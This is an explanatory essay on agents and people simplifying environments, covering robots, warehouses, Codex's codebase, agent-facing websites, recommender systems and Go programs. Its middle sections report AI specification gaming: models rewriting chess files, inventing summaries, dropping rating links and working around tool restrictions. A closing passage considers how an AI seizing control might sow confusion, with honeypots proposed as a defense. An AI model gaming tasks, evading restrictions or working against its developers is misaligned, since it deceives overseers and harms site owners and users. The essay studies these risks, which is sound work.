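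Its route-finding was just as simple. The corridors formed a grid, two intersections by four, so at each intersection Polly could turn north if its destination was to the north, and so on. It did not even have to remember which way it had decided to go, because it was already facing that way. Horswill's analysis matches each fact about the robot and its building with the work it saves:

| Fact | What Polly could do without |
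|---|---|
| Obstacles rest on a flat floor | Calculating distances from two images |
| The carpet is plain and obstacles are not | A general way to tell obstacles from floor |
| The building is a network of corridors | Planning over every position and direction |
| The corridors form a grid | Searching for a route |
| The robot faces the way it is going | Remembering its last decision |

Horswill uses this analysis to predict where a robot will fail and how to repair it. If the carpet in a new building has a pattern, only the second shortcut breaks, and a robot that recognizes the carpet by its color could keep the other four. The table can also guide changes to the building. The owner could lay a plain carpet, and would know that this replaces a general obstacle detector and nothing else.

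Such a list is harder to make when a machine's designers don't know what it relies on. Horswill notes that assumptions like these usually appear nowhere in a program's code, and that engineers may unconsciously choose test cases that satisfy them. Even the two-camera method has a hidden assumption that blank areas are flat. It needs this assumption to cope with a plain carpet, but as a result it could miss a cliff that was the same color all over. An AI that learned its own shortcuts might depend on features of its surroundings that neither it nor anyone else could name, so even redecorating could make it fail.

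### Choosing what to change

Computer scientists call the general problem environment design. Given a list of possible changes to an environment, a designer has to choose the set D that maximizes

V(D) − C(D),

where V(D) is how well the agent can do once the changes are in place and C(D) is what they cost, including upkeep. The designer may be a person or the agent itself. If it is a person, V should measure what that person wants, which may not be what the agent wants.

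The formula resembles the one for the ideal simplified picture of a maze, and it has the same difficulty. Twenty possible changes can be combined in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways, and the designer has to solve a planning problem to score each combination. Considering the changes one at a time is quicker but can miss the best combination. Suppose the parcel robot's usual route takes ten minutes, and another route would take four but has two locked doors. Unlocking both doors would save six minutes, but unlocking only one would save nothing, so a designer who tests single changes would leave both locked.

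One way around this is to imagine the best plan if nothing were in the way, and then list what is in the way. The robot's designer would imagine the four-minute route, come to the two doors, and decide whether saving six minutes justifies unlocking both. People seem to simplify mazes similarly, adding an obstacle to their mental picture only when an imagined path runs into it. This method won't always find the best set of changes, but it skips nearly all of the million combinations.

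An agent that designs its own environment could also treat the changes as ordinary actions and include them in its search, but this makes the search much larger. If the parcel robot has ten actions at each of six steps and adds five ways of rearranging the corridor, the number of sequences grows from a million to 15^6, or about 11 million. A search that covers only one delivery would also usually reject the changes, because their benefits are spread over many deliveries. It makes more sense to decide about the corridor separately and less often, which is a practical reason for Kirsh's distinction between actions inside and outside a task.

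### Rewarding an agent for predictability

An agent can also learn by trial and error to make its surroundings more orderly. In *SMiRL* (short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to prefer situations they could predict. The agent builds a model of how likely different observations are, and an observation is more surprising the lower the probability the model assigns it. A common measure of surprise is −log_2 p, where p is the probability, so an observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10. The agent alternates between updating this model and adjusting its behavior to reach less surprising situations.

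SMiRL agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, keep a humanoid figure from falling over, and escape from enemies in a maze, all without any reward for the tasks themselves. This can work in Tetris because clearing rows keeps the board low and familiar. New pieces keep falling whatever the player does, and a player who ignores them soon has a messy board that is different every time.

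The method depends on the world being disruptive, because in a quiet room an agent could avoid surprise by staring at a wall. The kind of simplification also differs between tasks. The Tetris player makes its world more orderly, while the maze agent only moves away from the part that is hard to predict, much as Kirsh's beaver avoids a difficult stream.

Predictable situations can still be hard to plan in. A chessboard follows its rules exactly and a locked door stays locked, but neither makes planning easy. A planner benefits from being able to predict the things that matter while still being able to reach its goal. The more telling result is therefore that Berseth and colleagues' agents learned their tasks faster when trained with SMiRL alongside ordinary task rewards. This suggests that order is useful to agents with other goals, which Sotala's argument depends on.

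These systems don't show that an agent would learn to simplify its surroundings without being built or rewarded to do so. Berseth and colleagues rewarded their agents for predictability, and Agre and Horswill wrote Toast's conventions into the program. Polly did not change its building at all.

Still, an agent would not need a special drive to simplify. Reinforcement learning tends to encourage whatever actions lead to more reward, and tidying up is one of them if it pays off soon enough. Take the kitchen robot that spends 1,800 seconds organizing the cupboards and saves 60 seconds on every meal from then on. Suppose that its training gives each meal γ times as much weight as the one before, where γ is less than 1. The total saving is then worth

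60 + 60γ + 60γ^2 + … = 60/(1 − γ)

seconds. If γ is 0.9, this comes to 600 seconds and the robot has no reason to organize anything. If γ is 0.99, it comes to 6,000 seconds and organizing the kitchen is clearly worthwhile. Whether the robot would discover this is another matter, because it would have to spend half an hour on something that brings no reward until later.

Researchers could test this by giving an agent either a single task or a long series of tasks and letting it rearrange its surroundings first, with a penalty for rearranging and no reward for tidiness. If it tidied up before the long series but not before the single task, it would be simplifying its world because simplicity was useful. If it tidied up equally in both cases, it would probably be copying a habit from its training data. This is a real possibility for language models because people have written so much about keeping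 things in order.

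## Where have workplaces, software and people already been adapted to machines?

People simplified environments for machines long before AI existed. These cases are useful because we can usually find out who made the changes, how much they helped and who paid for them.

### Factories, roads and warehouses

Robots install windshields in car factories, but technicians replace cracked ones. On the assembly line, every car arrives in the same position with a clean, empty frame. A technician has to remove the broken glass first and deal with whatever state the frame is in. Engineers have taken the unpredictable parts out of the factory task so that the robot doesn't have to handle them, an approach sometimes called environmental control.

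Ordinary cars also depend on environmental control, because they need smooth, hard ground, which is rare in nature. Elvidge and colleagues estimated in 2004 that hard surfaces, such as roads, parking lots and roofs, covered about 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 US states, an area roughly the size of Ohio. Drivers gained the most from the roads and parking lots, but taxpayers helped pay for them, and people who had another use for the land lost out.

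The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls adapting the environment to machines "enveloping", after "envelope", the engineers' term for the space in which a robot can work. One of his examples is the dishwasher, which works well inside a closed box with racks that hold the dishes still but would be useless at a kitchen sink. Floridi worries that as people build more of the world around machines, they will adapt their own habits to what the machines can handle. People already do this on a small scale when they buy plates to fit the dishwasher.

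In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer explains why machines need such help. His "stable-world principle" is that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas people evolved to deal with uncertainty. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu from Google searches. It missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, and after Google's engineers revised it, it overestimated flu for years. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that repeating the latest figure for doctor visits would have been more accurate. Recent AI systems cope much better with unfamiliar situations, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, but the rules of those games stay the same from one level to the next, while flu and search habits keep changing.

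Warehouses are the clearest modern case. In a traditional one, workers walk along the shelves and collect the items in each order. Kiva Systems, a company that Amazon bought in 2012, used robots to bring the shelves to the workers. Each robot slides under a rack, lifts it slightly and carries it across a level floor to someone who stands in one place. A central program selects the rack, and a laser pointer shows the worker which item to take. In the original system, Kiva's engineers automated the easy part of the job, moving identical racks between known locations, and left the hard part, picking up thousands of differently shaped objects, to people.

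Deutsche Bank analysts estimated in 2016 that the robots cut a warehouse's operating costs by about 20%. The time to prepare an order reportedly fell from more than an hour to about 15 minutes. These figures don't come from a controlled comparison, and newer warehouses may have been more efficient for other reasons. But the gain is plausible, since walking took up so much of the job before.

Adapting warehouses to robots made some things worse for workers. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that Amazon warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77% more minor ones. This could be because workers walk and climb less but repeat the same movements more often. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes an Amazon worker who worries that managers will measure his output against the robots' pace. Warehouse jobs have also become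 more routine, which makes workers more predictable but gives them less chance to learn skills that would help them find other work.

Engineers can sometimes simplify a machine's task without changing the physical world. Google's early self-driving cars compared their sensor readings with maps on which people had marked every road, signal and sign, so engineers had done much of the perceiving in advance. If a road no longer matched the map, because of a detour or a police officer directing traffic, the car prompted its human driver to take over. The cars therefore still depended on other people to keep the roads as mapped.

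### A codebase arranged for its programmer

In software, a machine can do much of the rearranging itself. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team had Codex, the company's coding agent, write all of a product's code, including the tests and documentation. In five months, the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged about 1,500 sets of changes. The result was about a million lines of code and a product with hundreds of internal users.

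Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to the surroundings rather than to Codex. When Codex failed at something, the engineers almost never told it to try harder. They asked what was missing, such as a tool, a rule or a piece of information, and had Codex add it. Several of the resulting changes spared Codex work that it would otherwise have had to repeat:

| Change | What Codex no longer had to work out |
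|---|---|
| A guide of about 100 lines that points to longer documents | Which instructions matter for the task |
| Decisions copied from chats into the codebase | Why the program is built as it is |
| Fixed layers that can depend on each other in only one direction | How far the effects of a change might spread |
| A separate running copy of the product for each change | Whether a fault came from that change |

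The third change resembles the orderly kitchen in which the cook Toast needs no plan. The codebase divides each part of the product into six main layers, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 ways for one layer to depend directly on another. A rule that dependencies can run only one way reduces this to at most 15 and prevents loops. Someone who changes the last layer, which users see on the screen, can be sure that nothing in the other five relies on it. Codex could have traced every dependency instead, but it would have had to do so again for each task.

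The guide shows that more information isn't always better. The team first put everything into one big instruction file, which left less room for the task and soon went out of date. Codex either missed important rules or followed the wrong ones. A stored macro that is seldom useful does similar harm.

Codex copies the patterns it finds in the code, including bad ones, so the code gradually became messier. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up. They then wrote down their standards as rules and handed most of the cleanup to Codex, which checks for violations on a regular schedule and proposes repairs. Most of these repairs take a person less than a minute to review.

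Of these cases, this one comes closest to an AI simplifying its own surroundings on a large scale. Codex wrote the programs that enforce the rules, and even the first version of its own instruction file, with some existing templates as a guide. But it did so because people asked it to, and the engineers decided which parts of the code should be orderly and what counted as orderly.

Lopopolo's team estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The team did not also build the product by hand to check, and the line count doesn't settle the question, since people might have built the same thing with less code. The estimate also compares Codex with human programmers, but comparing Codex in this codebase with Codex in an ordinary one would be more relevant. OpenAI released better models during those five months, so the team's growing speed may be due to the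 models as well as the environment. Lopopolo adds that nobody knows how well such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

The engineers gave up some control to work faster. Codex can merge changes without their review, and its code doesn't always suit their taste. That is acceptable for a product still in testing, where mistakes are easy to correct. The tidiness probably helps people too, since clear layers and up-to-date documents also make work easier for a new employee. It therefore isn't a shortcut that would let an AI outplan its designers.

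### Websites for agents

An agent that books flights or buys shoes has to use websites that other people designed for human eyes. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, argue that this is a mistake. If the agent gets a screenshot, it can't see what is inside a closed menu. If it gets the page's underlying structure, it has to read through masses of detail that only a browser needs. That structure can exceed a million tokens, and at $2 per million tokens, a task with 20 steps would cost about

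20 × 1,000,000 × $2/1,000,000 = $40.

A page written for agents might need only 5,000 tokens, and then the same task would cost 20 cents. The 5,000 figure is a guess and a million tokens is an extreme case, so the typical saving would be much smaller than two-hundredfold.

Lù and colleagues propose that websites offer a separate interface for agents, with only the information they need and standard actions that work the same way on every site. A company can currently rewrite the code behind a page so that it looks identical to people but completely different to an agent. A common standard would keep what the agent sees stable. Lù and colleagues list six principles for such interfaces, including safety, efficiency and ease of use for developers, but deliberately offer no prototype, so there is no measured gain.

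*Building the Web for Agents* (2025) presents VOIX, a framework for declaring what an agent can do on a website. It also cites a test on simulated websites in which agents did better when they could browse pages and send requests directly to a site's software than when they could only browse. This is some evidence that a more suitable interface helps, although developers had designed those request channels for other programs. *Agentic Web* (2025), a survey of the field, describes NLWeb, a project that encourages publishers to give agents a separate way to access their sites.

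Agents' users would gain most from websites adapted to agents, though the sites' owners would have to do the work. Lù and colleagues suggest that owners would benefit too, because agents strain websites by repeatedly loading whole pages. Many sites already make visitors solve puzzles to keep programs out, and these puzzles have become harder for people as agents have improved.

An agent's interface can also leave out actions that a person would have. For example, a store could let agents search and fill a cart but not change the delivery address. The agent then has fewer actions to consider and fewer ways to do harm, so simplifying an environment can make an AI safer as well as more capable, at least when someone other than the AI does the simplifying.

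### Swapping a hard task for an easy one

AI systems have also made their tasks easier without being asked, mostly through specification gaming, which means meeting a task's stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

In early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. The models could run commands on the computer where the game took place. Some stopped looking for good moves and rewrote the file that recorded the position so that Stockfish was losing. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in roughly a third of its games and DeepSeek R1 in roughly a tenth, though most attempts failed. Older models tried to cheat only after the researchers hinted that ordinary play would not work.

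The cheating models greatly reduced the effective complexity of their task, because editing a file requires almost none of the search needed to play chess against Stockfish. However, no chess player would accept the result as a win. The experiment also gave the models an unusually strong incentive to cheat, since they had no realistic chance of winning honestly.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the same tendency in eight more varied settings. In one, a model had to summarize several articles, one of which was an empty file. The scoring program checked only the format of the answers, so a model could get full marks by inventing a summary. In another, a model short of its sales quota could reach it by recording sales that did not count. Every leading model they tested cheated at least sometimes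 in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated the most and the two Claude models the least.

The customer service setting is closer to simplifying an environment. The model had to end each conversation, whether the customer was friendly or hostile, by giving the customer a link to rate its performance. A model can raise its ratings by leaving out the link when the customer is hostile, just as Kirsh's beaver can skip a difficult stream. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often each model left out the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones.

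They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The trained models cheated between 32% and 170% more often. On average, the rate rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding settings, perhaps because so much of the training was on coding problems. But some of the increase may come from greater ability. The models without this training had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as the one with the empty file, and a model that gets stuck early has no chance to cheat.

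Telling models to skip any task they could not do helped a lot in some cases. With this instruction, invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which dropped to 7%. This suggests that many of the models were trying to finish an impossible task rather than save work on a possible one. An agent that simplifies its environment to plan better would also do so when a task is difficult but possible.

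Similar behavior has occurred outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and obtained data that should have required a fee or an access token. Claude also used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organizations' systems.

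The best-known case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went to the site's spam, and investigators didn't learn of it until Anthropic told them almost three months later. Claude failed to recognize that the form had real consequences, and submitting it made nothing easier for Claude.

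Anthropic classes most of the other behavior as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The shortened addresses are perhaps the nearest thing to changing the world, because creating a new link slightly alters the internet and presumably made the tool accept a request it would have refused. But Claude was getting past a single obstacle and did not reorganize anything to make later tasks easier.

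In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed an incident involving DSEwiki, a little-known German site that a swarm of agents had reportedly taken over and turned into their own message board (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A shared message board can save agents from having to rediscover what one of them has already found. If nobody told the agents to set one up, and it helped them with their work, this would be a real case of AI systems adapting their surroundings unprompted. But agents can also fill a website with messages simply by imitating people, and in either case the burden falls on whoever runs the site.

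### Making people easier to predict

A recommender system, the program that chooses what appears in a social media feed, works in an environment made largely of people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them either by learning what its users like or by changing its users so that their preferences are easier to predict. He suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable in what they click on, so the system would get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

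For example, suppose that a feed shows someone 100 items, and that she clicks on half of them. Twenty items of angry political commentary, of which she would click on only 30%, would turn her into someone who clicks on such commentary 90% of the time. The feed would then get

(20 × 0.3) + (80 × 0.9) = 78

clicks instead of 50. It recovers the clicks it gave up once it has shown 30 items. A system that cares only about the next click would never start, because 30% is less than 50%. A system that cares about the total would start at once if it had learned that people change in this way. It would not need any concept of politics or manipulation.

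A feed benefits from users who reliably click on something it can supply. Predictability alone isn't enough, because someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worthless to the feed.

Many systems train mainly on short-term results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether rewarding a system only for immediate results, such as the next click, avoids the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a program causes in its own inputs, as when a feed changes the people who read it. Their simplest test gave an agent a choice between more reward now and more reward at the next step. An agent trained to value only the present should always take the reward now.

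The result changed when Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and the trainer regularly replaces the worst copies with variations on the best. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, but the trainer chose which copies to keep by how well they did over a longer period, so those that happened to improve their own future results survived. Some copies then gave up immediate reward to do better later. In a simulated recommender, the same kind of training made predictions more accurate sooner and led to larger changes in the simulated users' interests. Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by moving the copies between environments, so that no copy benefited from the changes it had made.

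Evans and Kasirzadeh gave systems longer-term rewards in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (first released in 2021). Their program recommended political posts to simulated users whose opinions could become more extreme. It learned to polarize users with early recommendations so that it could reliably please them with later ones, which is almost exactly Russell's mechanism.

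In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues looked for a way to catch such effects before a system reaches the public. They trained a model on records of user behavior to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then penalized the recommender for moving preferences too far from a baseline, such as the preferences users would develop without the system's influence. In their simulation, a recommender that aimed for long-term engagement shifted preferences considerably, and the penalty reduced the shift while keeping most of the engagement.

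All three studies used simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users would change. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a learning system can find and exploit a way to change people if one exists, but they provide no evidence that real people change as the simulated users did, or that a company's recommender has discovered how to change them that way.

Field experiments have tested whether feeds change people. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds of thousands of consenting users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. Users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube, varied how one-sided its recommendations were, and found little effect on the opinions of nearly 9,000 participants.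 But those participants watched only briefly, and Russell's mechanism could take months.

More recent studies of X, formerly Twitter, have found that changing the feed can change users' political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how often users saw posts hostile to the opposing party. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward that party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's own algorithm or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks. Switching on the algorithm made people use the site more and moved some of their political views to the right. Switching it off did not reverse this shift, probably because people kept following the accounts they had found while it was on.

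That last finding is the most relevant, because it suggests that a feed can have lasting effects on what a person chooses to see. But none of these experiments measured whether people became easier to predict, and a move to the right doesn't show whether they did. X's algorithm may also simply favor certain posts, with no tendency toward changes that bring later gains.

A feed that predicts someone better after a year may have learned more about her without changing her, so rising accuracy would not show that the feed had made her more predictable. For a better test, researchers could train a program to predict people's choices from their past ones, then stop updating it. They would randomly assign the same people to an algorithmic or a time-ordered feed for several months, then use the old program to predict their choices among a standard set of items. Both groups' tastes would drift, so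 the program would probably get worse at predicting both. If it predicted the algorithmic group consistently better, the algorithm would have kept those people more predictable than they would otherwise have been.

### Why people have done most of the simplifying

Machines in factories and warehouses haven't simplified their surroundings on their own initiative, but that is very little evidence about what a more capable AI would do. For most of this history, machines could neither change their environment nor work out which changes would help. A dishwasher, for example, can't build its own racks, and a warehouse robot can't stick barcodes on the floor.

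Language models that can edit files and use the internet are a better test, and they have had these abilities for only a few years. They have already removed obstacles without permission. However, people hear about such cases because they are unusual, and most involve an agent that could not finish its current task. Sotala's idea instead predicts that an agent will spend effort now to make many later tasks easier. Codex does this when it cleans up its codebase, but on a schedule that engineers set. The German wiki might be an unprompted example, though it is a single incident.

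The human cases do support another part of the argument, that changing the world can help a machine far more than modestly improving its abilities. They are also evidence against the idea that designers would be slow to notice this. Kiva's engineers thought of bringing shelves to workers when no robot could have suggested it, and OpenAI's engineers decided how to organize the code that Codex works in.

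## What happens when an opponent can make things complicated again?

The engineers who set up Kiva's warehouses had no rival putting obstacles on the floor. In a contest, though, anyone who loses out when things get simpler has a reason to complicate them again. Board games are useful for studying this because the record includes every move and it is often clear who was ahead.

### Who wants a simple position?

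A player who is ahead usually wants a simpler position, since every unsettled fight is a chance to lose the lead. A player who is behind wants a messier one for the same reason. But this advice assumes that both handle a mess equally well. Suppose that one player leads by 5 points with n fights left, that luck typically moves the result of each fight by 10 points either way, and that the leader gains an average of e points per fight through skill. The leader's chance of winning is then about

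Φ((5 + ne) / (10√n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average.

| Fights left | Equal skill (e = 0) | Leader fights better (e = 3) | Leader fights worse (e = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 79% | 58% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 36% |
| 16 | 55% | 91% | 14% |

If both players fight equally well, the leader should limit the number of fights. A leader who fights better can welcome more fights, although ending the game at once would be better still. A player who is both behind and weaker should stake everything on one fight, because having sixteen fights instead would cut the chance of winning from 21% to 9%.

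Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played the stronger program KataGo in July 2026. He started each game with a two-stone handicap, which put him about 17 points ahead, and lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose a long standard opening that filled much of the board early. According to Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), this left KataGo less room to catch up, and Shin won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points after mostly avoiding fights and taking secure territory, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game. Two wins are weak evidence for a strategy, but few people had expected him to win the match.

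### Did AlphaGo pay for simplicity?

Sotala had no citable source for his claim that AlphaGo gave up points to keep its games simple, but DeepMind has confirmed part of it. After AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie by half a point in 2017, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, not its margin, and so takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk" (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

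A program with this goal could give up points for two reasons. A smaller lead may be safer, which is what Sotala had in mind, or the extra points may make no difference to who wins. A formula from Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI*, which describes a Go program of that name, allows for both. If α is the expected lead, including the bonus points that White gets for playing second, and β measures how settled the game is, the chance of winning is

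1 / (1 + e^(−βα)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…. A 10-point lead in an open game (β = 0.2) wins 88% of the time, and a 2-point lead in a more settled one (β = 2) wins 98%. A program that gives up eight points to get from the first position to the second is buying simplicity. Near the end, when β is about 10, leads of 3.5 and 1.5 points both win more than 99.9999% of the time. A program that lets its lead shrink from one to the other gets nothing in return.

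The second pattern is better documented. Morandin and colleagues write that programs like AlphaGo choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win narrowly. A later paper on the same program, *SAI* (2019), explains that when the chance of winning is very high or very low, the program can't distinguish good moves from worse ones. This also fits the game AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol. A player who is behind should look for complications, but Kierulf points out in *Wishful Thinking* (2016) that AlphaGo made threats its opponent could easily refute, which lost more points.

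Narrow wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because players who are far behind usually resign, and the games that reach a final count tend to be close. All of AlphaGo's games against Lee ended in resignation, so they have no final margins.

DeepMind's commentary on the fifth game against Lee gives mixed support for Sotala's reading. AlphaGo let a group die that it could have saved, and its estimated chance of winning barely changed. Fan writes in *Challenge Match* that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game, which a program seeking simplicity would have taken. Later, with its chances at about 85%, AlphaGo played a solid move instead of protecting the center, which fits Sotala's reading better. Fan took this move as a sign that AlphaGo was confident of winning.

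AlphaGo also did not generally favor tidy positions. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe how it invaded corners early and left out the usual follow-up moves, so the corner stayed unsettled. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the outcome in each part of the board depends on the other parts. They had KataGo predict who would end up with each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which predictions changed together. The parts of the board were slightly more interdependent in games by Leela Zero, a strong program, than in games by today's professionals, and more interdependent in today's professional games than in those from before 2016. So strong programs have not made Go simpler, and people who learned from them now play more complicated games.

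Cerioli and colleagues also found that entanglement was largely independent of who was winning. This is compatible with leaders trying to simplify the game, since their efforts could be canceling out those of opponents trying to complicate it.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that AlphaGo gave up points to simplify the game. Indifference to points explains its careless endgames better, and some of its solid moves fit either explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers could estimate α and β before and after each move that gave up points. AlphaGo was simplifying if β usually rose when α fell, whereas the points didn't matter if β stayed the same.

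Indifference to the margin of victory has a practical use. If one move always wins by half a point and another wins by 40 points a tenth of the time and otherwise loses by one, the second has the better average, 3.1 points, but loses nine games out of ten. A program that maximized its average score would choose the second, and Morandin and colleagues give this kind of mistake as one reason why rewarding a program for its score tends to make it weaker. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that KataGo compromises by adding a small reward for score, which gives it some incentive to keep points that don't affect the result.

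### A game that nobody can complicate

In checkers, the right program can now handle any position an opponent creates. Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but the proof needed only about 10^14, or one in five million.

The researchers worked backward from finished games, recording whether each position was a win, a loss or a draw, until they had covered every position with ten pieces or fewer. According to IEEE Spectrum, the database holds 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Computing the positions with up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996. A second program searched forward from the start of the game and could stop following a line of play as soon as it reached a position in the database.

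The forward search could also skip most moves. To prove that a player can avoid losing, a program has to consider all the opponent's moves but only one good reply to each. With ten moves available at each of six turns, it examines about 10^3 sequences instead of 10^6.

This worked because checkers gets simpler as it is played. Captures remove pieces, and players can put them back only to crown a king. Players also can't invent new moves partway through, whereas opponents outside games usually can.

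### Finding the positions a program misreads

An opponent can also complicate a game by playing quietly. Older chess programs examined a huge number of moves but only up to a certain depth, so people learned to play for advantages that would appear after that point. Vladimir Kramnik won two games this way against Deep Fritz in an eight-game match in 2002. In the sixth game, he sacrificed a piece for an attack, which suited the program much better. It found a sound defense, and Kramnik resigned. The program struggled in the quiet positions but handled the wild one better than Kramnik did, so a position is only complicated relative to a particular planner.

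Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it was far better than any person. In the main attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and it also worked on other leading Go programs.

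KataGo's developers began training it on such positions in December 2022. By May 2023, it beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without searching ahead, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But attackers could keep training too. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, adapted the ring attack to newer versions of KataGo. They also found an unrelated trick, described in *Positional adversarial training*, that makes KataGo give away two stones needlessly.

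The researchers then repeatedly trained an attacker and retrained KataGo to resist it, this time over more rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that each new version of KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers but not the next one. The table shows how often new attackers won. The search figure is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
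|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |

More search sometimes helps the defender a lot. One attacker described in *Iterated adversarial training* won 81% of its games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. But the defender used far more computing power than the attacker, both during play and in training, where the attacker needed about 5% as much.

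A different design did not solve the problem either. *Vision transformer* reports that the original attack still worked against a nearly superhuman Go program the researchers built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. These results were presented at a conference in 2025, but the newest KataGo network they cover is from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, so it is unclear how well the current version would resist a new attacker. Shin's wins in 2026 don't settle this, because he reportedly relied on his handicap and a cautious style rather than a trick.

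These attacks are relevant to planning because the ring isn't complicated for a person, who can see that it is in danger. KataGo saves an enormous amount of search by quickly estimating which stones are safe. That shortcut works very well in ordinary games, where rings like this seldom matter, but the attacker wins by making one matter. Unlike nature, an opponent looks for cases where a planner's shortcuts fail, and can use machine learning to find them. A shortcut that works in a million ordinary cases may therefore still be unsafe to use in a contest.

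### Who controls the board?

Outside games, simplifying the environment favors whoever can keep it simple. Suppose clearing a corridor takes the parcel robot five minutes and saves two minutes per delivery. The robot makes up the time after three deliveries if the corridor stays clear, but it may never do so if a rival can block the corridor again in ten seconds with one heavy box. The rival has the easier task because blocking any one spot closes the whole corridor. A locked door would solve the problem if only the robot could open it.

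The side that makes things complicated can also have the advantage. A commenter on Sotala's post mentioned encryption. Choosing a random 128-bit key takes a computer almost no work, but an attacker trying every key has to test up to 2^128 of them, or about 3 × 10^38. This complexity is a good defense because it burdens only the attacker, while the key's owner can still read the message easily.

An AI trying to take control from its developers would start far behind, in the terms of the earlier model, because the developers could change its permissions, replace its tools or switch it off. It might therefore want more confusion rather than less, particularly if it could handle confusion better than people do. Sotala similarly suggests that an AI might complicate any part of its plan that an opponent could otherwise predict and block. The AI would have more freedom to simplify things that nobody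 had a reason to defend, such as a purchasing system that everyone found tedious.

### Active honeypots

Sotala proposes making human reactions hard to model, a defense he calls "active honeypots". In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake database, that exists only to attract and expose intruders. An active honeypot would expose an AI that tried to remove it. Sotala describes the idea in one sentence, without examples, and leaves the details open.

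Complexity can also hamper the defenders. If nobody can predict how a company will respond to an emergency, its own staff may get in each other's way. An elaborate system also contains more mistakes for an intruder to exploit. A workable honeypot would need to resemble encryption, giving people a simple procedure to follow and the AI a difficult problem to solve.

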